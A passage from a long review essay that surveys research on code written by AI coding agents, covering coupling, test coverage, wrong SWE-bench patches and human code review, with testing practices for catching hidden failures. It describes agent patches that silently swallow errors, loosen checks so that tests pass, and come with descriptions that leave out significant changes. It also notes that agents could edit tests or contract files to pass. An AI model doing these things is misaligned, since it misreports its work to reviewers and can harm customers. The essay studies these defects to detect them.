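These percentages measure only whether the service worked. A separate program checked the dependencies between modules by scanning the imports for breaches of the layer order, and its results don't affect the percentages. The layer requirement alone lowered scores in two rows and slightly raised them in the other two. Faults in database queries and ORM use were the leading causes of failure, accounting for about 45% of the agents' logic errors. The study shows that agents struggle to meet many requirements at once, which could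 lead them to break a design rule, but a fall of 27 or 30 points doesn't measure added coupling.

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) conclude in *AI-Generated Smells* that more capable models write more bloated and more coupled code. They gave five models 90 programming problems, each solvable in a single file, and separately had MetaGPT, a system of several cooperating agents, build whole programs from product requirements. The whole programs often had tight coupling between modules, including unstable dependencies. They also describe a "Modular Mirage", in which the agents divide the code into files without giving each file a coherent purpose.

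Model strength is less clearly linked to coupling than to bloat. Zhu and colleagues say that stronger models, such as the largest Qwen3-Coder, write longer methods on the single-file problems, but a single file can't show how modules depend on each other. A stronger model may also write more because it solves more of the problem. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) analysed 65,663 short programs from 73 models. They caution that a wrong program can look simple because parts of the solution are missing, so they also examined the correct programs separately and adjusted for length.

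Two other results together make it hard to accept, as a general rule, that stronger models write more coupled code. GPT-5.5 solved the most steps in SlopCodeBench and had the lowest erosion, at 0.49. In Slater's small experiment with the book-lending service, GPT-5.1 followed the layering rule every time, while the much weaker Llama 3 8B usually broke it. Neither result refutes Zhu and colleagues, since erosion isn't coupling and Slater used a single prompt.

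### Prompts and the existing architecture

Zhu and colleagues also report that more detailed prompts didn't prevent the decline in quality. In their single-file experiment, however, the detailed prompt mostly set the output format and supplied a function template, with no mention of dependencies. Orlanski and colleagues had more success with a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. It reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, though the share of steps the model fully solved dropped from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, the prompt improved the first version of the code, but quality still declined as the agent extended it.

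The effect of a prompt may depend on the code that the agent is changing. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same 60 changes to two versions of a web service for a pet clinic. In the version built with Spring, a common Java framework, a new business rule is a further statement in an existing method. In the version built with OfficeFloor, it is a new function that a configuration file links to the others. Each version went through the changes ten times under each of five conditions:

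- the change request alone
- a request for well-structured code
- an automatic quality check that could trigger a rewrite
- the formula for scoring the structure, included in the prompt
- a review by a second AI agent

The total complexity of the finished code varied little, by 7% to 20% depending on the measure, but its arrangement varied more. Across the first four conditions, measures of arrangement varied 2.7 to 10 times as much in the Spring version as in the OfficeFloor version. When the prompt included the scoring formula, the agent arranged the Spring code much like the OfficeFloor code written without special instructions. The AI reviewer led the agent to concentrate the OfficeFloor code in fewer places, but that code's coupling stayed the same.

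Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, which has an interest in the comparison, but also reports that the more concentrated code did better on comprehension, cost and time. The coupling measures cover only the Java code, and the study counts OfficeFloor's configuration files separately. Because those files contain some of the connections between functions, the Java figures may understate how much the functions depend on each other.

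### How the results fit together

The studies differ in what they measure, where the agents started and how long the researchers followed the code.

| Study | What it measures | Starting point | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Smells in the dependency graph | Established Java projects | Six months after adoption |
| Ghimire and Damian | Breaches of written import rules | Existing projects | Single commits |
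| He and colleagues | Warnings and complexity | Existing projects, half with three contributors or fewer | Months after adoption |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Complexity in functions, redundant code | Nothing | 3 to 8 steps |
| Dente and colleagues | Working behaviour under structural rules | Nothing, for the results above | One task |
| Zhu and colleagues | Smells in functions, classes and packages | Nothing | One task |
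| Sagenschneider | Amount and arrangement of complexity | One small web service | 60 changes |

An agent that adds another branch to a long function makes the function more complex but leaves the dependency graph unchanged. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that this may be why complexity rose after Cursor's adoption while smell counts in Java projects stayed about level, but they say that nobody has tested this explanation.

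Whether an agent starts with existing code may matter as much. In an established project, it can see where earlier developers put database code and which modules they imported, but in an empty folder it has to decide these things itself, and a poor early decision affects every later step. So agents could produce badly coupled new programs, as Zhu and colleagues found, and still do little visible harm to an older project in six months. The harm might show over a longer period. In the Java study, the gap between code growth and smell growth was still widening when the study ended, and the researchers recommend looking again after a year or more.

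The two studies also cover different models. Most projects in the Cursor study adopted the tool between August 2024 and March 2025, while SlopCodeBench includes models from 2026. Better models may have reduced some of the problems that He and colleagues measured, though SlopCodeBench shows that functions still grow more complicated as newer agents extend them.

There is fairly strong evidence that agents make functions more complex, but weak evidence that they add harmful dependencies to established projects. The evidence is weak even for dependencies that tools can detect.

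### Couplings that these measures miss

Ca, Ce and the smell counts miss every coupling that has no import, such as a shared cache key or list, the order of two jobs, or a copied business rule. They also don't increase when a module reads another module's private data through an existing import. Complexity scores don't help because most of these changes add at most one branch. SlopCodeBench counts duplicated code, which could reveal a large copied block but not a one-line rule that two modules express differently.

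The measures also miss callers that depend on how a function fails. Suppose the agent had written the same broad handler in `get_rate` but had it return 1.0 instead of using billing's table. Billing's handler would still never run, but `rates` would import no other module of the program, its instability would stay at 0.25, and there would be no new smell under Arcan's definitions.

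## Why passing tests miss these defects, and tests that reach them

A handler that returns 1.0 adds nothing to the dependency graph, but a test can expose it by making the feed fail and checking what billing does with the invoice. The example patch would pass a test suite that never makes the feed fail, or one that does but checks too little afterwards.

### Lines that no test runs

Coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Suppose the exchange rate program has a single test, in which the feed returns 0.0067 and `get_rate` must return the same number. The test runs six of the ten lines that the example patch adds. It misses the line that raises `RateUnavailable` and all three lines of the defective handler.

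Moran and colleagues measured test coverage for real patches. They started with 4,882 agent pull requests in the AIDev collection and kept only merged pull requests from projects that had at least ten from agents and that would build. That left 213 pull requests in Java and 1,664 in Python. For each one, they ran the project's whole test suite with a tool that records which lines run. If the agent had changed the tests, they then removed those changes and ran the suite again, to separate the coverage of the existing tests from what the agent's tests added.

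The existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. The researchers also sorted the added lines by type and counted a line as missed if no test ran it.

| Type of added line | Missed in Java | Missed in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Try-catch code | 86.0% of 43 | 81.0% of 1,356 |
| Raising an exception | 67.5% of 80 | 82.3% of 536 |
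| Calling a method | 36.7% of 403 | 73.6% of 4,516 |
| Assigning a value | 16.1% of 671 | 63.1% of 9,472 |
| `if` condition | 13.3% of 308 | 62.5% of 3,094 |

The Java tests missed a much larger share of error handling than of ordinary code, but the highest figure is based on only 43 lines, and the Java projects that the researchers could run were smaller than usual. The Python figures are more reliable, and the gap there is narrower because the tests missed most of the ordinary code too. The researchers labelled each line by its innermost construct, so a `return` inside a handler probably counts as a return rather than as try-catch code. A missed line may be correct, but if it were wrong, no test would fail.

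### The tests that agents write

Of the agent pull requests that changed program code, 49.6% also changed tests. Where Moran and colleagues could measure the effect, the agents' test changes raised coverage of the new lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. All of that gain came from 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Many of the other Java pull requests already had full coverage. In Python, 74.8% of the pull requests without a gain added tests, but those tests ran code other than the agent's new lines.

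In *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests touching a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. They didn't examine what the tests check.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people, which none of the figures above do. It covers 18,375 merged pull requests in which an agent took part and 95,759 that showed no sign of one, from 391 Java projects. Overall, the two groups changed tests almost equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of a test change were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. Tests added with an agent's help also more often included a check on the result. In the 95 projects they could build, the researchers detected no difference in how well the tests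 covered the changed program code.

Untested error handling may therefore be as common in people's patches as in agents'. Milanese and colleagues didn't report coverage of error handling separately, so we can't tell from their study.

Milanese and colleagues did find that pull requests with an agent added tests more often than those without one, but modified or deleted existing tests less often. They also cite a benchmark in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. They attribute this to agents working by reacting to failures. An outdated test of an error contract may give an agent no failure to react to, because a test that never makes the feed fail will pass whatever the handler does.

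There is little evidence about tests that span two modules. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used a language model to judge, among other things, whether a change to an interface came with an integration test, which runs the connected parts together. It found no significant difference between agents and people. But this is weak evidence, because the tool agreed with human labels in only 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the question, below the 80% the study required.

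### Wrong patches that pass

Coverage shows that a line ran, not that it behaved correctly. Suppose a second test sets up the feed with no rate for a made-up currency and asserts only that `get_rate` returns something. The two tests together run all ten lines of the example patch, and both pass.

Researchers have looked for wrong patches of this kind in the results of SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives agents real issues from Python projects and accepts patches that pass tests from the developers' fix. The patches below come from different generations of agents, so they illustrate which defects tests can miss, not how good current agents are.

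*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 accepted patches from three older tools. The benchmark had run only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When run against all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. The easiest remedy is therefore to run the whole suite.

To find wrong patches that even the whole suite accepts, they built PatchDiff, which looks for inputs on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix behave differently. It works in four steps:

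1. Find functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the changed code, and keep up to ten with the shortest route.
2. Give a language model both patches and ask for tests of each function that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. Have the model repair tests that fail with both patches.
4. Run each test 20 times with each patch. Keep it only if it passes every time with one and fails at least once with the other.

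PatchDiff found different behaviour in 29.6% of the patches. One of them loosened a validation check in SymPy, a mathematics library. A user reported that SymPy rejected an ordinary point with an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. In simplified form, the agent's patch was:

```diff
-if any(imaginary(c) for c in coords):
+if evaluate and any(imaginary(c) for c in coords):
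     raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

The agent's patch removes the reported error, but it also removes the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. The bug was in how the program recognised imaginary numbers, and the developers fixed it there. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with a truly imaginary coordinate and expects the `ValueError`. The developers' fix passes this test, and the agent's patch fails it.

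Another patch in the study tries to catch `SympifyError` without defining the name. Python looks up the name in an `except` line only when an exception reaches that line, so the patch runs normally until the code in the `try` block raises an exception, and then it fails with a `NameError`.

A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. They estimate from the sample and the earlier test failures that 11.0% of all the accepted patches were wrong.

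A later study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), added tests for the benchmark's 500 human-checked tasks and reran 11,041 accepted patches from the leaderboard's top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), more than the earlier study had. Researchers have since used these verdicts to test AI reviewers.

SWE-ABS produces its tests in two stages. In the first, a language model writes tests for lines that no test has run yet and that affect the changed code or depend on it. In the second, a model writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass the benchmark's original tests. Three models vote on whether each patch really differs from the developers' fix. If it does and still passes, a model writes a test to reject it. The first stage is limited to the function or class that the patch changes, so it could produce a test that runs the handler in `get_rate`, but it wouldn't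 target the billing code that uses the returned rate.

Neither study reports how many of the wrong patches weakened error handling, and neither method is designed to make operations fail. The shares of wrong patches show that passing tests is weak evidence of correctness in general.

### Rules from code review

Developers state some requirements only in review discussions. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such design constraints from six projects to build SWE-Shield, a benchmark that links 1,787 constraints to 495 issues. Three language models vote on whether a patch satisfies or violates each constraint, or whether the constraint doesn't apply.

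One constraint allows a file-locking function in Django, a web framework, to catch `BlockingIOError`, which means that another process holds the lock. An agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a much broader class that includes disk and file system faults, so a caller could mistake a faulty disk for a locked file.

The researchers then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, to measure whether patches that pass the tests are also more likely to respect the constraints. The highest value among seven combinations of agent and model was 0.1157. By the published percentages, 78% of that combination's patches that met every applicable constraint passed the tests, compared with 66% of its other patches. Passing the tests is therefore very weak evidence that a patch respects the project's constraints.

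The true association may be somewhat stronger, because random errors in the models' verdicts would push V towards zero, and people agreed with 80.8% of the verdicts in a sample. The paper says it left out cases where no constraint applied, but counting those patches as non-compliant reproduces the highest value exactly from its percentages. The constraints also cover performance and code structure, so V isn't specific to error handling.

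*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the defects discussed here and uses tests instead of the models' verdicts. It takes requirements from review comments and, with the help of a language model, builds 303 repair tasks around them in 75 Python projects. Each task has a planted bug, a functional test that checks whether the reported problem is gone, and a constraint test that checks the reviewer's requirement. A task is valid only if one reference repair passes the functional test but fails the constraint test, and another passes both. This shows that fixing the bug doesn't guarantee meeting the requirement, and that a repair can do both.

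About half of the tasks (152) concern how code reports errors. In one, the planted bug makes a data library silently accept a type of data it can't export. The functional test checks that an error occurs, and the constraint test checks that the message names the unsupported type.

Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional test, but 221 of them (34.3%) failed the constraint test, even though the instructions stated the constraint. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, repaired 114 of the tasks about errors, and 31 of those repairs violated the constraint. Across all tasks, stating the constraint reduced the share of GPT-5.5's working repairs that violated it from 45% to 30%. It also led some models to fix fewer bugs. GPT-5.4-mini's share of working repairs fell from 71.6% to 61.7%.

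The same pairing separates the versions of `get_rate` when the feed times out:

| Version | Functional test: the report finishes | Constraint test: billing holds the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fails | Fails |
| Agent's patch | Passes | Fails |
| Sound fix | Passes | Passes |

### Whether stronger tests ask too much

A test can be unfair to an agent if it requires something the issue never mentioned. In one SWE-ABS example, the task was to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The added test uses a non-text password, such as a number, and 25 accepted patches fail because they don't convert it to text. The developers' fix converts it, but the issue as the paper summarises it doesn't mention such passwords.

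SWE-ABS uses a model to find and loosen tests that are tied too closely to the developers' fix, for instance by requiring the exact wording of an error message. It also loosens a test when a correct alternative patch fails it. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks, while an earlier tool did so for only 10. Even with these precautions, the difference could come from better tests, stricter tests or both. The 51 undecided patches in the PatchDiff sample suggest that many disputes over whether a patch is correct have no clear answer.

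The complaint is weaker when the test covers an existing error contract. The change requested in the nightly report issue applies only when the feed is slow, so a test that billing still holds the invoice when the feed has no rate just protects existing behavior. The timeout is different because the original code crashed, and someone has to decide what should happen instead. A developer should make that decision before writing the test, and SWE-Gate's results suggest telling the agent about it too.

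### Making each operation fail

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the program responds. The first step is to list the operations in the changed code that can fail and what each caller should do when they fail. For `get_rate`, the failures are a timeout, a missing rate and an answer that isn't a number. Library documentation and old error logs are good sources for the list.

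The next step is to cause each failure in a test and check the result where it matters, which here is in billing. Suppose the billing code shown earlier is the body of a function called `process`. This test replaces the feed with one that always times out:

```python
def test_timeout_holds_invoice(monkeypatch):
    def time_out(currency, timeout):
        raise Timeout

    held, sent = [], []
    monkeypatch.setattr(feed, "fetch", time_out)
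    monkeypatch.setattr(invoices, "hold", held.append)
    monkeypatch.setattr(
        invoices, "send", lambda inv, total: sent.append(inv))

    invoice = Invoice(currency="JPY", amount=100_000)
    invoices.process(invoice)

    assert held == [invoice]
    assert sent == []
```

`monkeypatch`, a tool from the Python testing library pytest, replaces part of a program during a single test. Here it also replaces `hold` and `send` with stand-ins that record the invoice, so the test sends nothing to a customer.

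Only the sound fix passes this test. With the original code, the `Timeout` escapes from `process` and the test fails. With the agent's patch, `get_rate` returns 1.0, billing sends the invoice for 100,000 dollars, and the first assertion fails. The test also fails if billing's table contains a yen rate, because billing then sends the invoice at the old rate.

A shorter test could call `get_rate` directly and expect `RateUnavailable`. It would run faster and locate the fault more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether billing still handles the exception. The test through billing would also keep passing if a developer later introduced `FeedTimeout` as a subtype of `RateUnavailable`, because billing would still hold the invoice.

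The missing rate needs a similar test with the same two assertions. For the answer that isn't a number, the job should stop, so the test has to expect the `ValueError`:

```python
with pytest.raises(ValueError):
    invoices.process(invoice)
```

The injected failure also has to match the real one. If the feed client raises its own `Timeout` type and the test raises Python's built-in `TimeoutError`, the test exercises a failure that never happens in production. A slower but more realistic test connects the real client to a small local server that accepts the request and never responds.

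### Comparing the old and new versions

PatchDiff compares an agent's patch with the developers' fix, which a project doesn't have when it is still looking for one. It does have the old version. Running the old and new code on the same failures shows what the patch changed, and nobody has to work out the right answers in advance. A short function can record each result:

```python
def outcome(get_rate, currency):
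    try:
        return "returned", get_rate(currency)
    except Exception as exc:
        return "raised", type(exc).__name__
```

The broad handler is appropriate here because the function's whole purpose is to report what happened. For yen, the comparison gives:

| What the feed does | Original code | Agent's patch, empty table | Agent's patch, after billing has run | Sound fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
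| Answers 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Has no yen rate | `RateUnavailable` | 1.0 | 0.0067 | `RateUnavailable` |
| Times out | `Timeout` | 1.0 | 0.0067 | `RateUnavailable` |
| Sends text that is not a number | `ValueError` | 1.0 | 0.0067 | `ValueError` |

The issue asked for a change only when the feed times out. The sound fix changes only that row, while the agent's patch changes three. The comparison also exposes the hidden coupling, because the agent's version returns different results for the same input depending on whether billing has run. This difference shows up only when the comparison is run in both states, so it helps to run it once with any shared data empty and once with it filled.

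A person still has to judge each difference, including the sound fix's change from `Timeout` to `RateUnavailable`.

### Breaking the handlers on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether tests catch mistakes. A developer or tool makes a small harmful change to the program, called a mutant, and runs the tests. If they all pass, they would also miss a real mistake of that kind. Traditional tools make simple changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, while SWE-ABS has a language model write more realistic ones.

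For error handling, a few mutants are enough to start with. Suppose the project has adopted the sound fix and the three failure tests described above.

| Change to the program | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| `get_rate` returns 1.0 after a timeout | Timeout |
| `get_rate` no longer checks for a missing rate | Missing rate |
| Billing does nothing instead of holding the invoice | Timeout, missing rate |
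| `get_rate` catches `Exception` instead of `Timeout` | None |

The last mutant survives because the tests inject only expected failures, so they check that the handler catches enough but not whether it catches too much. To detect the mutant, a developer can add a test in which `feed.fetch` raises a `TypeError`, as a programming mistake in the feed client might, and check that the error escapes from `process`.

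Mutants are also useful before an agent starts work. If a developer makes `get_rate` return 1.0 on every failure and all the tests still pass, the tests would not catch the example patch.

### Testing the agreement between two modules

Many projects test each module separately, with stand-ins for the others. Billing's test might replace `get_rate` with a function that raises `RateUnavailable` and check that billing holds the invoice. This test still passes after the agent's patch because the stand-in still raises an exception that the real function no longer propagates.

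The timeout test above avoids this by running the real `rates` module with the real billing code. When two modules belong to different teams or run as separate services, that may be impractical. A contract test then checks each side against one shared description:

```python
# rates_contract.py
FAILURES = {
    "feed times out": RateUnavailable,
    "feed has no rate": RateUnavailable,
    "answer is not a number": ValueError,
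}
```

The tests for `rates` cause each failure and check that the real `get_rate` raises the listed exception. The tests for billing replace `get_rate` with a stand-in that raises each listed exception, and check how billing responds. The agent's patch passes the billing tests but fails all three `rates` tests. An agent could edit the shared file to make them pass, but the diff would show that the contract had changed.

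Couplings that don't involve a failure need tests that recreate the conditions in which they matter. For the list of currencies that one module shares with its callers, a test can remove an item from the returned list, call the function again and check that it returns the full list. A test for the order statuses that a program stores by position needs a database with records from before the patch. A test for jobs that depend on each other's output can run them in the opposite order and check that the later result is still right or clearly marked as out of date.

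### Costs and limits

These tests take little time for one patch but a great deal for a whole program. If a test suite takes five minutes, running it on 12 mutants of the handlers in one patch takes an hour, and running it on 1,500 mutants covering every handler in a large project takes more than five days. It makes sense to start with the failure paths that a patch changes and with operations where a wrong result would do serious harm, such as payments and permissions. The number of possible failure combinations also grows quickly, so a team will usually test only a few, such as a timeout followed by a failed database write.

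Language models can help write these tests. PatchDiff used GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, and still found hundreds of patches that behaved differently. But the expected results should come from a person or a written contract, because an agent that has just made `get_rate` return 1.0 may write a test that expects 1.0.

Stand-ins also need maintenance. When the feed's owner changes how the real service fails, the fake feed still fails in the old way and the tests still pass. By contrast, tests that check the exact text of an error message fail even after harmless rewording.

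Tests can't catch some failures. A test can inject only the failures somebody thought of, and it can't reproduce every difference between a developer's computer and the production system, such as the macOS restriction that silently stopped Wu's backups for 60 days. Outside callers that the project's developers don't know about may depend on the old error contract. Some projects are also hard to run outside their own environment. Moran and colleagues couldn't build and measure 4 of the 14 Java projects or 21 of the 55 Python ones.

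The feed can also send a wrong rate without any visible error. If it sent 149 yen per dollar instead of 0.0067 dollars per yen, every version of `get_rate` would return it as a valid rate. Fault injection would find this only if someone had decided which rates are believable and written a check to reject the others.

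## Why human reviewers miss these defects, and review practices that help

A human reviewer can question things that nobody thought to test, such as why an exchange rate function needs a table from billing. A reviewer could catch both defects in the example patch even if every test passed. Several obstacles make this less likely, and most of them apply to patches written by people as well as those written by agents.

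### What the diff leaves out

Review tools usually show the changed lines and a few unchanged lines around them. For the example patch, they show only part of `rates.py`, so a reviewer sees billing's handler only if they look for callers.

Farrag's count of review comments that name something outside the change roughly indicates how often reviewers look beyond it, but the published share of 6.5% is probably too low. In a check on agent pull requests, about 82% of the references the method flagged were real, but it found only about 59% of all such references. Correcting for both errors gives roughly 9%, though this estimate is loose because the check turned up few missed references.

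Many of these comments have nothing to do with callers. One reads, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function", which points the agent to code it could have reused. The count also excludes any reviewers who checked every caller, found nothing wrong and left no comment. The share of such comments rose with project size, and the rise was similar for agents' and people's pull requests.

Reviewers who owned the project or belonged to it were not clearly more likely than other reviewers to name items outside the patch. This is a reason to doubt that a rule about who reviews, such as the senior sign-off that the press reported at Amazon and the company denied, would by itself get reviewers to open the calling code.

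Reviewers also often overlook structural changes. Farrag cites a study in which developers discussed the architectural effects of only about a third of the changes that significantly altered a project's modules. The example patch changes the structure much less, because only one of its new imports connects two of the project's own modules.

Removed checks are hard to notice for a different reason. A reviewer can ask whether an added line is right, but a deleted condition leaves only simpler code that looks fine. In the password-reset patch described earlier, the new loop is shorter and easier to read than the old one, and nothing in it suggests that disabled accounts ever needed special treatment. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) suggests closer review of agent pull requests that delete a lot of code, but notes that researchers still have to connect such patterns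 to actual risks. That rule would miss the password-reset patch, which removes only one condition.

### Added code that looks careful

The handler in the example patch logs a warning that includes the currency and the error, and it has a fallback. Reviewers often ask for these things. To see the harm, a reviewer has to look beyond the handler and work out what billing receives when the handler runs.

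An error handler could plausibly make a patch look safer than it is, but the evidence for this is thin. In the closest experiment, reported in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a coding exercise, some with explanatory comments and some without, and measured how closely each programmer's submission matched the AI's code. The comments significantly affected how much of the code programmers adopted, regardless of their experience. Comments don't change what code does, so a surface feature influenced a decision that should have depended on the code. But these programmers were completing an exercise, not reviewing a patch, and an error handler, unlike a comment, can change what code does.

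### Reviewers who know that an AI wrote the code

Developers say they treat AI-written patches with more suspicion. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI's pull request than a person's. If still unsure, 43.9% would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19.4% for a person's. More than half (55.2%) would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI's patch, compared with 28.5% for a person's. Such reasoning could expose a swallowed error if they think to include a failing feed.

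People may not review code the way they say they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record how 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the output of a fictional AI tool. Only some participants saw the label on any given part, so the researchers could compare how people reviewed the same code with and without it.

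When code was labelled, participants spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line part that took around 15 seconds to review, and about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more, on a 25-line part. Many said afterwards that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length as before, and the researchers treat shorter jumps as the sign of closer reading.

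The label also affected what some participants looked for. One test manager expected logical errors from people and quality problems from AI, so paid less attention to the labelled code. The label included the prompt behind the code, and seven participants treated that prompt as a requirement and checked the code against it. A reviewer who checked the example patch this way would be falsely reassured, because the patch delivers the requested report that doesn't crash.

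Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they did not measure whether anyone found them. To keep the files short and self-contained, they removed lines that wrote log messages or called code in other files. The same preparation would have removed from the example patch both the warning that makes its handler look careful and the link to billing. Every file was entirely new, so participants had no deleted lines to review.

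Other experiments disagree about whether labeling code as machine-written affects whether reviewers accept it. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a suggested revision. Telling them that an AI had written it had no statistically supported effect, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In an older experiment that Rahman and colleagues also cite, 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when the label named a machine as the author.

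*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) tested whether an author's seniority and disclosed AI use bias code reviews. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied the author's seniority (junior or principal engineer) and whether they had used AI. Seniority biased the reviews, but disclosed AI use did not. This matters for agents because they often work under a person's name. In Farrag's data, 53% of the comments on agent pull requests were on ones a developer had opened from their own account. Reviewers could therefore judge the same patch differently depending on who submits it.

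*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received code reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew their attention to particular places in the code. The developers found a larger number of minor problems, but they did not find a larger number of serious ones or save any time.

None of these experiments reports whether reviewers notice a swallowed error or a hidden coupling. They show that a warning label is a weak remedy and that reviewers miss more mistakes in complex code. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that reviewers often miss these two defects.

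### Descriptions that leave things out

Many reviewers read a pull request's description before its code, and when an agent makes the patch, it usually writes both. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) checked 23,247 agent pull requests for descriptions that didn't match the change. The study scored each one on three things: whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, whether the patch changes the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. When tested on 600 hand-labelled pull requests, it found 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches.

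They then sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by type. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes that weren't in the patch. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes. That share was 40.5% among refactoring patches, which are meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Omissions matter more here because a reviewer who looks for a promised change will notice that it's missing, but has no reason to look for one that nobody mentioned.

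Projects merged 107 of the 172 flagged pull requests from the four agents other than GitHub Copilot, or 62%, compared with about 82% of the unflagged ones from the same agents. Some of the 107 were false alarms, but a mismatch clearly did not prevent merging. Across all five agents, projects merged only 28.3% of flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others, which makes reviewers seem better at catching mismatches than they were. The flagged rate is so low because 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests came from Copilot, and projects merged just eight of those. Most of Copilot's mismatches were claims of missing changes, so many of these patches were probably unfinished.

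It isn't clear that agents describe their work worse than people do. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents' descriptions matched their own commit messages slightly less well than people's did (0.86 against 0.88 similarity). Ogenrwot and Businge compared descriptions directly with the changed code and found agents slightly ahead (0.83 against 0.78 on one measure). Both studies measured similarity of wording or meaning, and leaving one important consequence out of a description hardly changes that score.

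Suppose the agent had described the example patch like this:

> Handle feed errors in `get_rate` so that the nightly report no longer crashes. Log a warning and use the last known rate.

This is a reasonable summary of the code and would probably pass all three parts of Gong and colleagues' score. But it omits that the last known rate belongs to billing, that the function returns 1.0 when there is no such rate, and that billing will stop holding invoices. The example patch also passes the three quick checks that Gong and colleagues suggest for reviewers: that the diff isn't empty, that the description isn't too brief for the amount of code, and that the description contains no template text.

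### Large patches and long queues

The typical agent patch is about as large as the typical human one. Pham and Ghaleb found a median of 90 changed lines in three files for agents and 88 lines in four files for people. But agents open millions of pull requests a month on GitHub, and reviewing so many can take more time than reviewers have, even when each patch is of ordinary size.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found that 38% of the 600 rejected agent pull requests it examined had closed with no meaningful human involvement. One maintainer who did respond wrote "This is a LOT to review" and asked for smaller pull requests. Farrag cites research on ordinary code review in which a smaller share of comments were useful when a change touched more files. This correlation fits Singh's finding about complex code, though changes that touch many files may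 also be harder in other ways.

AI tools can also add to a reviewer's work within a single pull request. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a suggested patch. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the suggestions, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them too. The slowdown disappeared when the tool showed the suggestions only to the author and collapsed them for the reviewer.

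Some teams respond to the volume of AI-generated code by reading less of it. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that most teams in a New Relic survey said they often release such code without checking it line by line. The leaders surveyed also rated AI-generated code above code written by their own staff. The article gives no percentages, and New Relic sells software that monitors programs after release, so it benefits if companies conclude that review isn't enough.

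### Why projects reject agents' patches

If reviewers often caught weakened error handling, it might show up among the reasons for rejecting agents' patches. Three studies sorted samples of rejected pull requests by reason. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353, *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 306 bug fixes, and the third study is by Ehsani and colleagues. The table omits some smaller categories.

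| Recorded reason | Peralta and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues | Ehsani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible reason, or no meaningful human review | 33.1% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Duplicate, outdated, unwanted or similar | 31.2% | 24.8% | 31% |
| Failed build or tests | 35.7%, together with the next row | 6.9% | 17% |
| Wrong or incomplete code | See above | 6.2% | 6% |

In the two studies that counted it separately, wrong or incomplete code accounts for about one rejection in sixteen. Abujadallah and colleagues report that projects rejected 46.4% of the bug fixes from the four agents they studied, but judging by their sample, only about 3% of all those fixes ended in a recorded rejection for wrong or incomplete code. They found one rejection for breaking existing behaviour, and none of the three studies has a category for hidden failures or harmful dependencies.

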